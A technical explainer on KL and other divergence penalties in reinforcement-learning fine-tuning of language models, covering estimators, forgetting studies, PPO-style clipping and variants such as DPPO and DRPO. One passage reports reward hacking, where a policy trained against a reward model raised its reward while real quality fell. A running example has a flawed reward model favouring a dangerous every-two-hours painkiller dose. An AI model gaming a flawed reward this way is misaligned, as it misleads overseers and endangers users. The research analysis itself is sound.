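where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Both terms are averages over the new policy's own outputs, so they combine into one:

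$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = -\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$$

Z does not depend on π, so J is highest when the KL divergence between π and π* is zero. The best policy is therefore π*, whose probability for each output is the reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

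Suppose a flawed reward model scores the three replies about painkillers from the first section, and gives the highest reward to the dangerous one.

| Reply | Reference policy | Reward | Best policy, β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one tablet every six hours | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| B: one tablet, four times a day | 0.05 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| C: one tablet every two hours | 0.05 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
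| Reverse KL from the reference | 0 | | 0.05 | 0.28 | 1.53 |

Each time β halves, the factor that favors C over A is squared, from 2.7 to 7.4 to 55. The penalty slows the rise of C only because the reference policy rarely gave that reply. It would have slowed a harmless reply with the same starting probability and reward just as much.

The formula also shows how much protection a given β offers. If an output is a million times rarer than another under the reference model, it needs a reward 13.8β higher to become equally likely. With β = 0.05, that is 0.69, which is less than the difference between a right and a wrong answer when they earn 1 and 0. The penalty also rules out outputs with zero reference probability, but this adds little protection because language models give some probability to almost every sequence of tokens.

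Under the KL penalty, outputs with equal rewards keep their relative odds. With right-or-wrong rewards and a β close to zero, the best policy gives only right answers, in the same proportions as the reference policy. If the reference model gave one correct proof twice as often as another, the trained model would too. The reward doesn't require this, and it may be the best argument for using KL to preserve the reference model's behavior.

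### What a replacement would have to match

KL suits text because it adds up over tokens. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where y_{<t} stands for the reply so far. An average KL of 0.01 per token gives 5 nats over a reply of 500 tokens. Total variation does not work this way. It can never exceed 1, and the total variation at each token gives only an upper limit on the total variation between whole replies.

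A replacement would also need to be practical to estimate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2500 possible replies of 500 tokens, so no computer can compare two policies on every reply. Estimating reverse KL only requires running the reference model on the replies that training already generates.

Finally, the KL-penalized objective has a closed-form optimum, so developers know before training which policy it should produce. On small problems, researchers can use this to check whether an implementation is approaching that policy. An alternative measure could lack one of these properties and still be worth using, but developers would notice the loss.

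### Estimating KL from samples

Training software usually estimates the KL from the probability ratio of each sampled token, using one of three common formulas. The table shows the results of each formula for the yes-or-no assistant whose "no" answers went from 1% to 50%, a change with a reverse KL of 1.61.

| Estimator | Value if the sample is "no" | Value if the sample is "yes" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
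| K1: log(new/old) | 3.91 | −0.68 | 1.61 |
| Squared: ½ log(new/old)² | 7.65 | 0.23 | 3.94 |
| K3: log(new/old) + old/new − 1 | 2.93 | 0.30 | 1.61 |

K1 comes straight from the definition and is right on average, but single samples vary widely and can even be negative. K3 adds a term that averages to zero and offsets some of this variation, so it is also right on average and is never negative. The squared version is accurate when the two policies are close, but it is biased, badly so in this example. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise by computing the KL at each position over all possible next tokens, not just the sampled one.

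Training needs the gradient of the KL as well as its size, and a good estimate of the size can give a bad estimate of the gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) discusses this problem. Changing the weights affects the KL in two ways, by altering the log-ratio of each reply and by altering how often the model produces that reply. If a developer adds the estimate to the loss and lets the software differentiate it, the software treats the sampled replies as fixed and leaves out the second effect.

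For K1, the part that the software does compute is zero on average. In the sigmoid policy, the log-ratio changes at a rate of 1 − p for a "yes" and −p for a "no". Weighting these rates by how often each answer occurs gives p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. A developer who uses K1 in this way therefore adds noise to training but no penalty, whatever the value of β.

K3 in the loss does restrain the policy, but for a single output it follows the gradient of the opposite KL, which averages over the reference policy's outputs. That penalty has a different optimum:

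$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the painkiller example with β = 1, this optimum gives the dangerous reply C a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.26. Oddly, the squared estimator gives the correct gradient when differentiated, even though its estimate of the KL is biased.

Another mistake is to penalize each token in a reply separately. An early token becomes part of the context for later tokens and so affects their KL, but a per-token loss leaves out this effect. Tang and Munos found these mistakes, which they call bugs, in widely used open-source training software and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

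The practical effect depends on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward for the same amount of KL, probably because the two directions of KL are nearly equal over short distances. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, which required the policy to move much further. K3 in the loss reduced the KL only slightly, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily, and faster when it accounted for later tokens.

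Developers can also subtract the KL estimate from the reward, so that the ordinary reward update accounts for the change in which replies the model produces. For K1, this gives the correct gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss, using full training runs on maths problems with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. K1 trained stably in the reward but was unstable in the loss at several penalty strengths. K3 was stable in the loss, but in the reward it made training collapse, wholly or partly, at every strength tested.

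K1 in the reward also gave better models than K3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, the Qwen model scored 64.0% with K1 and 61.3% with K3 on a test of school maths, and 64.7% and 52.5% on college biology, which it had not trained on. For Llama, the larger gains were in maths. Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement to the correct gradient that K1 gives in the reward. However, the same β need not restrain the model equally, because the two methods penalize different directions of KL. Weaker penalties gave higher scores throughout the study, so part of the gap could come from K3 in the loss acting as a stronger penalty.

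When many of the training replies came from out-of-date versions of the model, runs without a KL penalty became unstable. Adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss kept training stable. The penalty towards the reference policy thus helped keep individual updates reliable, which is the first purpose of a regulariser.

A comparison between KL and another measure can therefore be misleading if the KL version has one of these bugs, because its poor results might come from the implementation rather than from KL itself.

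### Does KL predict forgetting?

The most direct evidence that KL tracks forgetting comes from *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each task, they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning over dozens of runs with different settings. They measured forgetting on six unrelated language tests and, for the robot, on opening and closing drawers.

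Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of old ones, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new skill only by forgetting more. The reinforcement learning runs on language models had no KL penalty, yet their policies stayed closer to the original model than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

To look for a cause, the researchers built a small problem that they could run hundreds of times. They first trained a three-layer network to classify clothing pictures and to label handwritten digits as odd or even, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even picture. They then trained it only on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. They plotted forgetting against several measures of change and fitted a quadratic curve to each plot. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

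| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL averaged over the original policy's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL averaged over the trained policy's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Change in the network's internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |
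| Change in the network's internal activations, L1 | 0.52 |

The R² of 0.96 quoted in Lambert's textbook comes from this toy problem. For the language models it was 0.71, which the researchers attribute partly to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. They report no R² for the robot. They published the comparison with rival measures only for the toy problem, so the evidence that KL outperforms total variation comes from one small network and one pair of tasks.

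Fisher-weighted weight change was a weak predictor, even though it approximates KL over short distances. One likely reason is that, as in the sigmoid example, sensitivities measured at one point are a poor guide to a long move. Of the two KL directions, the one used in the standard penalty was the slightly weaker predictor, but a gap of 0.03 on a toy problem is too small to justify switching.

Shenfeld and colleagues went beyond correlation by working out, for the toy problem, the set of correct labels closest in KL to the original network's answers. They then used ordinary supervised training on those labels, and the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. Both results suggest that the final policy matters more than the algorithm that produced it.

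They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to on-policy data, meaning replies that the model itself generates during training. Keeping only the correct replies gives the policy closest in reverse KL to the current one among all policies that are always correct. The closed-form optimum approaches this same policy as β goes to zero. On the chemistry task, an algorithm that used only the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. An algorithm that used fixed examples, both good and bad, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

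Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same view of on-policy data using larger Llama and Qwen models. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points without reducing performance on the other tasks. However, the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

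*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also found mixed results with models of seven and eight billion parameters. KL and forgetting had a moderate positive correlation on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another. Each correlation came from only six runs, so these results are a reason to be cautious about the general law, but they don't refute it.

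A theoretical result may explain why the findings vary. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves an upper bound on how much reward a model loses on an old task. The bound depends on the KL measured on that old task, over partial replies that the old policy would write. KL on the new task is a proxy for this quantity, and limiting it can prevent forgetting only if the new data resemble the old closely enough. That may be true when a model learns chemistry from questions much like its earlier ones, but there is no reason to expect it for a rare prompt about overdoses.

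### Predicting forgetting and preventing it

A measure that predicts forgetting is not necessarily the best one to penalize. The language-model runs in *RL's Razor* differed in KL because of their algorithms and settings, and none used a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was about the same, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. On-policy training already kept forgetting low, so there was little left for the penalty to prevent.

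Penalising a measure can also weaken the relation to harm that made it look useful. Training with a KL penalty favours harmful changes that raise reward at a low KL, which training without the penalty has no particular tendency to find. In the painkiller example, run X reworded the advice and run Y tripled the dose, and both had the same KL. If ordinary training hardly ever produced changes like run Y's, KL could predict harm very well across thousands of runs, but a KL penalty would still not favour X over Y.

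## Total variation and other ways to compare output probabilities

Measures that use only output probabilities cannot distinguish run X from run Y in the painkiller example, but they give different weight to a rare output becoming common or a common one disappearing. They also differ in how well training software can estimate them from a few samples. When the aim is to limit a single step, how well a measure can be estimated matters more than the choice between KL and total variation.

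### The f-divergence family

KL, total variation and several other measures are f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities at each output. With P for the new policy and Q for the old one,

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x Q(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)$$

where f is a convex function (its graph never bends downwards) that equals zero when the ratio is 1. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, list the functions behind the common members. Writing u for the ratio and M for the average of P and Q, they give these measures:

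$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Reverse KL:}\quad & f(u)=u\log u, && \textstyle\sum P\log\frac{P}{Q}\\
\text{Forward KL:}\quad & f(u)=-\log u, && \textstyle\sum Q\log\frac{Q}{P}\\
\text{Jensen–Shannon:}\quad & f(u)=\tfrac12\big[u\log u-(u+1)\log\tfrac{u+1}{2}\big], && \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|M)\\
\text{Total variation:}\quad & f(u)=\tfrac12|u-1|, && \textstyle\tfrac12\sum|P-Q|\\
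\text{Chi-squared:}\quad & f(u)=(u-1)^2, && \textstyle\sum\frac{(P-Q)^2}{Q}
\end{aligned}$$

The table applies them to two changes in the yes-or-no assistant.

| Measure | "No" rises from 1% to 50% | "No" falls from 50% to 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Forward KL | 0.64 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Total variation | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Chi-squared | 24.3 | 1.0 |

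Total variation and Jensen–Shannon treat the two changes as about equally large, and both have maximum values (1 for total variation, ln 2 for Jensen–Shannon). Chi-squared divides by the old probability, so a rare output that becomes common dominates it. Total variation, by contrast, gives little weight to the loss of a rare output. If "no" fell from 1% to zero, total variation would be only 0.01, even though the assistant had stopped giving that answer.

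For small changes, most of these measures differ only by roughly constant factors, so choosing among them just rescales the budget. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) expands f around a ratio of 1 and finds that both directions of KL are about half the variance of the ratio, taken over the old policy's outputs. Jensen–Shannon is about an eighth of the variance, and chi-squared equals it exactly. When "no" goes from 50% to 51%, the variance is 0.0004, KL is about 0.0002 and Jensen–Shannon is about 0.00005. Total variation is 0.01 for the same change, and it doesn't follow the pattern because it has a kink at zero change.

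"Small" here means that every ratio is close to 1, which may not hold even when little probability moves. For example, if a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, less than 1% of the probability has moved, but half the variance of the ratio is 0.49, about fifty times the forward KL. This case is common in language models because their vocabularies are very large and most tokens are rare at any given point.

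### PPO's clipping rule

PPO replaced TRPO's KL budget with a rule that needs only the tokens in the sampled replies. For each token it computes the ratio r of the token's probability under the current policy π to its probability under the sampling policy μ. It then maximises

$$\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where A is the advantage, and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearer end of the range. With ε at a typical 0.2, a token in a good reply earns nothing more once its ratio passes 1.2, so its gradient becomes zero. A token in a bad reply gets no further push downwards once its ratio is below 0.8. If a token has moved the wrong way, the minimum keeps its gradient, and training can still correct it. GRPO uses the same rule, often with the upper limit raised to 1.28, a variant called Clip-Higher.

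Clipping stops the algorithm from pushing a token's probability further from its old value, but updates for other tokens can still change that probability because they all change the same weights.

Qi and colleagues connect this rule to total variation through the identity

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu,\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\,|r-1|\,\big]$$

Total variation is half the average of |r − 1| over all the tokens that the sampling policy might choose. PPO checks |r − 1| only for the sampled token, so in effect it estimates that average from a single sample. In the yes-or-no example, where total variation is 0.49, a sampled "yes" gives an estimate of 0.25 and a sampled "no" gives 24.5. Weighted by how often each answer is sampled, these estimates average to 0.49, but neither is accurate on its own.

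Two cases from Qi and colleagues show how this affects a language model. The last row adds a KL divergence computed over two outcomes, "this token" and "any other token", and averaged over the sampling policy.

| | Rare token rises | Common token falls |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the sampling policy | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Probability under the current policy | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
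| PPO with ε = 0.2 | clipped | passes |
| Probability moved | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| Two-outcome KL | 0.0095 nats | 0.18 nats |

PPO blocks the smaller change and allows the larger one. The common token's fall is about 19 times as large under both KL and total variation, so the problem comes from judging the change by a single ratio, not from KL. The fall is only just within PPO's limit, since at 0.79 the token's ratio would be 0.798 and PPO would clip it. The limits themselves are more lopsided, because PPO lets the rare token rise by only 0.00002 but lets a token at 0.99 fall by almost 0.2.

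Low-probability tokens are sampled often enough to matter. Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a probability of 1% or less. The mismatch between the generating and training programs also makes the probability ratios of these tokens fluctuate before any training.

### Limiting the divergence instead of the ratio

Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which keeps PPO's structure but changes the test. For each sampled token, the algorithm first checks whether the update would move the token's probability back towards its value under the sampling policy. If so, it keeps the update. If the update would move the probability further away, the algorithm estimates the divergence D between the two policies' distributions over the next token, and drops the update if D exceeds a limit δ. In symbols, it multiplies each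 token's term r·A by a mask:

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A_t(r_t-1)>0 \text{ and } D_t>\delta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Computing D over a whole vocabulary at every position takes too much memory, so they offer two approximations. The Binary version lumps together every token except the sampled one. Total variation then becomes

$$D^{\text{Bin}}_{\mathrm{TV}}=|\mu(y_t)-\pi(y_t)|$$

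and the KL alternative is the two-outcome KL in the table above. As Yao and colleagues point out, the Binary total variation equals μ|r − 1|, so DPPO amounts to PPO with a clipping range of δ/μ in place of ε. With δ = 0.15, a token that starts at 0.0001 may rise to about 0.15, and one that starts at 0.99 may fall to 0.84. The rare token in the example now passes, and the common one does not.

The Top-K version tracks the 20 most likely tokens under the sampling policy, plus the sampled token if it is not among them, and groups the rest as "other". Both versions can underestimate the divergence but never overestimate it, because changes within a group can cancel out. Suppose the three painkiller replies were single tokens. Run X moves 0.85 of the probability from A to B and leaves C at 0.05, so if the sampled token is C, the Binary version measures no change. Top-K would include this shift.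 In one training run, the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so Top-K misses very little. The Binary version still trained models about as well as Top-K.

### An improvement bound for finite replies

TRPO's improvement bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is infinite when later rewards count in full, as they do in language-model training. Qi and colleagues derive two bounds that avoid this problem. Let J be the expected reward, L′ the gain estimated from the old replies, ξ the largest absolute reward and T the maximum number of tokens. Then

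$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L'-2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L'-4\,\xi\,\bar D$$

D_max is the largest total variation at any position. D̄ is the total variation summed over a reply's positions and averaged over replies from the sampling policy.

The estimate L′ treats each token's change as if the rest of the reply still came from the sampling policy. The error for one token is therefore at most the shift in that token's distribution times the shift in the distribution of the remaining tokens. If no position shifts by more than D_max, the distribution of the T − t tokens after position t can shift by at most (T − t)D_max in total. Adding up the errors over all positions gives the bound with the square. The bound with D̄ instead uses the fact that total variation never exceeds 1.

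If rewards lie between 0 and 1, replies are 500 tokens long, and every position shifts by 0.001, the error term is 0.5 in the squared bound and 2 in the bound with D̄. If only one position shifts, by 0.2, the error terms are nearly 20,000 and 0.8. The bound with D̄ is therefore the useful one when a few tokens account for most of the change. Neither bound is close to certifying the actual algorithm. With a limit of 0.15 at every position, the squared bound's error term is about 11,000, while the true gain cannot exceed 1.

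### Experiments with DPPO

Qi and colleagues first tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 1,460 maths problems it was already known to be able to solve. A stable algorithm should reach nearly 100% accuracy on them. DPPO did, while two algorithms without a trust region collapsed, even at a learning rate of only one millionth. DPPO also collapsed when the researchers measured change from probabilities the training program had recomputed, instead of those recorded when the replies were generated. Many open-source programs use recomputed probabilities. Skipping the recomputation also saves about a quarter of the training computation.

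To find the updates responsible for the collapse, they started with an algorithm that had no limits and added the weakest mask that would keep it stable. The mask only had to block updates that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a badly rewarded reply, which made up at most 0.5% of all updates. PPO's clipping would block them too, since a fall of that size always takes the ratio below 0.5. The experiment is good evidence that training needs some limit, but little evidence about which one.

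In a more direct test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, removing the clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 10% made GRPO learn considerably faster. Removing only the upper limit helped little. Removing only the lower limit made learning fast at first, but the policy then lost its variety and its reward fell. The tokens that GRPO clipped most often included digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which the researchers see as important for reasoning. The lists of most-clipped tokens also include "the" and the comma, and they don't show how often each token occurs overall, so they are weak evidence for that claim.

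The main experiments used about 13,000 maths problems and five set-ups: Qwen3-8B-Base, the already trained reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and three variants of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians. In all five set-ups, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and reached a higher final score. GRPO collapsed on the reasoning model. CISPO, which caps large ratios but never drops a token's update, collapsed in one of the other runs. DPPO worked well with either total variation or KL as its divergence.

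The improvement in these runs probably came from looser limits on rare tokens, and can hardly have come from tighter limits on common ones. In four of the five set-ups, the total-variation limit was 0.2, and GRPO clipped ratios below 0.8 or above 1.27. A fall of more than 0.2 takes any token's ratio below 0.8, so with these limits DPPO never blocks a fall that GRPO would allow. It would even have let the common token drop from 0.99 to 0.80. On rises, DPPO is stricter than GRPO only for tokens whose probability starts between about 0.74 and 0.80.

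Qi and colleagues published the AIME results as training curves. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report numerical scores in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, where they ran DPPO as a baseline for a refinement called CPPO. The scores are average percentages on AIME 2024 to 2026.

| Model | GRPO | CISPO | DPPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9 | 28.8 | 28.2 | 31.9 |
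| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 24.0 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 38.2 | collapsed | 49.2 | 54.8 |

DPPO beat GRPO in every comparison, by 11 points on the largest model but by only 0.3 on the post-trained 1.7B model. CISPO did slightly better than DPPO on the three smaller models but failed on the largest, so the trust region seems useful here mostly for preventing such failures. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on these same tests, which inflates every method's results, and three years of AIME contain only 90 problems.

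### Limits that depend on position

CPPO limits changes to early tokens more tightly than changes to later ones, because an early change alters the context of every token after it and so counts for more in the improvement bound. Mao and colleagues give each position a weight w that falls linearly from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last, and require w·D to stay within δ. If δ is 0.2, D can be at most 0.2 at the first token and 0.25 at the last.

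CPPO also keeps a running budget for each reply. If the weighted divergence so far has averaged more than a second limit δ_b, the next token gets less room:

$$w_tD_t\ \le\ \min\Big(\delta,\ \ \delta+\delta_b\sum_{j<t}w_j-\sum_{j<t}w_jD_j\Big)$$

The settings for Qwen3-1.7B are δ = 0.15 and δ_b = 0.015. If we ignore the weights and the first ten tokens have an average divergence of 0.02, their total divergence is 0.20. This exceeds their allowance of 10 × 0.015 = 0.15 by 0.05, so the limit for the eleventh token drops from 0.15 to 0.10.

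DPPO and CPPO used the same divergence estimate and the same δ in the comparison above, so the gain of 1.9 to 5.6 points comes from how CPPO distributes the limit along the reply. Each of the two mechanisms helped on its own. Assigning the position limits in random order worked less well, which supports the idea that early tokens need tighter control. Replacing total variation with KL gave about the same results, as it had for DPPO.

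### Smooth penalties

A mask switches a token's update off abruptly, and once a token is outside the limit, nothing pulls it back. Yao and colleagues replace the mask with a penalty in a method they call DRPO, which maximises

$$r_tA_t-\frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\,\mu(y_t)\,(r_t-1)^2$$

This multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by a weight. When an update moves a token's probability away from its value under the sampling policy, the weight is 1 − |π − μ|/δ. With δ = 0.2, a token whose probability has moved by 0.1 gets half its usual gradient, one that has moved by 0.2 gets none, and one that has moved by 0.3 gets half its usual gradient in the opposite direction. When the update moves the probability back towards the sampling policy, the weight is 1 + |π − μ|/δ, which makes the gradient larger than usual.

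The factor μ(y) makes a large difference for rare tokens. An earlier method, SPO, uses the same penalty without μ(y), so the penalty's expected value is a version of chi-squared. With both limits at 0.2, the common token in the two-case example gets a weight of 0.04 from SPO and 0.05 from DRPO. The rare token gets −494 from SPO and 0.95 from DRPO, so one such token could outweigh the rest of the batch under SPO.

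In six set-ups with models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters, DRPO matched or beat the best of the other methods, which included DPPO. Training without a limit did well in some set-ups, but accuracy declined in three of the six, in one case from 25% to 17%. SPO and GRPO were often unstable, especially when the model ran in an 8-bit number format.

Penalties based on forward KL and on total variation also did worse than DRPO. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the penalties' gradients. The KL penalty's gradient depends on the sampled token's ratio, which reintroduces PPO's problem. The total-variation penalty's gradient is equally strong however far the token has moved. Both penalties were computed from the sampled token's ratio rather than the full distribution, so the result is evidence more about one-sample estimates than about the two divergences. KL did well in the masks of DPPO and CPPO,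 where it served only as a threshold.

Yao and colleagues credit most of DRPO's improvement to its pulling probabilities back when they move outside the limit, but this cannot happen at the reported setting of δ = 12.5 if the formula is taken literally. A probability can never move by more than 1, so the weight in the formula stays between 0.92 and 1.08. Because the weight never reaches zero or turns negative, the method should behave almost like training without a limit. Yao and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

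*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* penalises the variance of the ratio by subtracting λ(r − 1)² from each token's term, with λ = 0.04. It argues that hard clipping discards rare tokens that lead to a solution, whereas a penalty only weakens their effect. But the penalty can also reverse their effect. For a token with an advantage of 1, the gradient changes sign once the ratio passes 13.5, and at a ratio of 100 the reversed gradient is about seven times as strong as the gradient would be without the penalty.

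*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* reports a headline relative gain of 17% over GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 29.2 to 34.2 on average over five maths tests. That run reused replies from up to four earlier rounds of training. With fresh replies only, the method scored 29.5, while GRPO with Clip-Higher scored 30.9. On a seven-billion-parameter model, the method's best score was 57.55, against 57.50 for Clip-Higher. The method's main benefit appears to be that it can learn from older data, at least in a small model.

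Many of these comparisons come from overlapping groups of researchers (Xiangxin Zhou, for example, co-wrote the DPPO, CPPO and DRPO papers), so an independent replication would be more useful than another variant.

### Training without a reference penalty

DPPO, CPPO and DRPO all measure change from the sampling policy, and their objectives contain no penalty for moving away from a fixed reference. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* deliberately omits that penalty to concentrate on the task reward. According to Yao and colleagues, the Kimi k1.5 and k2.5 recipes penalise the squared logarithm of the ratio. This is the squared KL estimator from the previous section, used here to limit each step. Yao and colleagues found such a penalty harder to tune than their own when they applied it only outside DPPO's limit.

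Lambert reports that GLM-5, Kimi K3 and his own group's terminal agents also omit the reference penalty. One reason for the penalty is that a reward model's scores can be wrong on unfamiliar text, which isn't a concern when a program checks the replies instead. Omitting the penalty also avoids running a second model over every reply.

When the reward does come from a reward model, limiting each step is not enough to stop the policy from learning to exploit errors in that model. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges replies to general requests. After 150 steps, DPPO raised the win rate, adjusted for reply length, from 59.4% to 80.9%, and GRPO raised it to 77.1%. By step 450 DPPO's reward had climbed further, from 51 to 70, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues call this reward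 hacking. They avoided the problem by reporting the earlier checkpoint, and did not test whether a reference penalty would have prevented it.

### Other divergences from a reference policy

For total drift, replacing KL with another f-divergence changes which policy training aims for. Wu and colleagues show that under certain conditions the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;g\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

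where g is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For reverse KL, g is an exponential, which gives the formula in the previous section.

The table compares the results for the painkiller replies, whose rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for the dangerous reply C. The penalties have equal strength for very small changes (β is 1 for both directions of KL, 4 for Jensen–Shannon and 0.5 for chi-squared). The last two columns show the results when every penalty is ten times weaker.

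| Penalty | Probability of A | Probability of C | A, weaker penalty | C, weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Reverse KL | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.00000004 | 1.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.00004 | 1.00 |
| Forward KL | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.045 | 0.95 |

Chi-squared limits the dangerous reply most, because its penalty for raising an output's probability keeps growing in proportion to the ratio. The reverse KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, and the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties level off. Forward KL best preserves old outputs. The reference policy gave reply A 90% of the time. With the weaker penalty, the policy under forward KL still gives it 4.5% of the time, while the policy under reverse KL almost never does.

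Diversity and protection from a flawed reward therefore favor different divergences here. A developer who trusts the reward and wants varied answers has a reason to use forward KL, while one who suspects that the reward model overrates some rare outputs has a reason to prefer chi-squared, which has its own guarantees.

Total variation works badly as a reference penalty. Each unit of probability moved from A to C raises the reward by 2 and the penalty by β, no matter how much has already moved. So with β at 2.1 the best policy is the reference, while at 1.9 it drops reply A completely and raises C to 0.95. Total variation also predicted forgetting less well than KL did in the toy problem of *RL's Razor*.

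Total variation does not meet the conditions for the general formula because its derivative takes only two values. Chi-squared does not meet them because the formula can produce negative probabilities. In the painkiller example, the formula gives reply A a negative probability when β falls below 0.075, and the true optimum then sets A's probability to zero. Adding KL to chi-squared keeps every probability above zero, and Wu and colleagues also cover this mixture.

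### What changes without KL's closed form

Replies with equal rewards keep their relative odds under every divergence that satisfies the conditions, because the factor g depends only on the reward. Reverse KL has the advantage that λ cancels when two replies are compared, so the comparison doesn't depend on the other possible replies. With the other divergences, λ stays inside g, and finding it for a prompt requires the rewards and reference probabilities of all possible replies.

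One popular method avoids this difficulty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of replies of which people preferred one, without building a separate reward model. It assumes that the probability of preferring reply a to reply b is the sigmoid of the difference in their rewards. Solving the formula above for the reward gives βf′(π/π_ref) + λ, and λ is the same for both replies, so it cancels:

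$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\!\left(\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right)-\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right)\right)$$

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call this approach f-DPO. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, they use it with Jensen–Shannon divergence, forward KL and α-divergences, a family that runs between forward and reverse KL. They report that these penalties balance agreement with human preferences against diversity of replies, and that the choice of divergence affects calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

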